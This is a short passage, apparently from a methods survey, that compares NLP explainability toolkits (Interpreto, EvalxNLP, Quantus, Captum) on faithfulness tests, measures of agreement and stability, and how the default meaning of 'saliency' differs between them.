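| Interpreto | Text classification and generation | Ten attribution methods and two measures of faithfulness |

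For a text classifier, EvalxNLP measures concentration and agreement with human highlights, and Quantus or Captum can measure stability under small changes to the input. Neither EvalxNLP nor Interpreto lists a measure of agreement between methods or of variation across training seeds, so the analyst has to write code for these.

The toolkits also differ in how they test faithfulness. Dhaini and colleagues use soft masking instead of tests that delete whole tokens, citing evidence that such tests are inaccurate. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* cites a different comparison, in which comprehensiveness and sufficiency did better than four alternatives. Soft masking favours methods with larger scores unless the analyst corrects for this, so reporting both kinds of test is safer than relying on one.

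Default settings can change a result without the analyst noticing. In EvalxNLP, "saliency" is the vanilla gradient, but in Interpreto it multiplies the gradient by the input by default. On BERT, the vanilla gradient was far better than gradient × input at finding the tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted. Two studies that both report using "saliency" may therefore have tested methods of very different quality.
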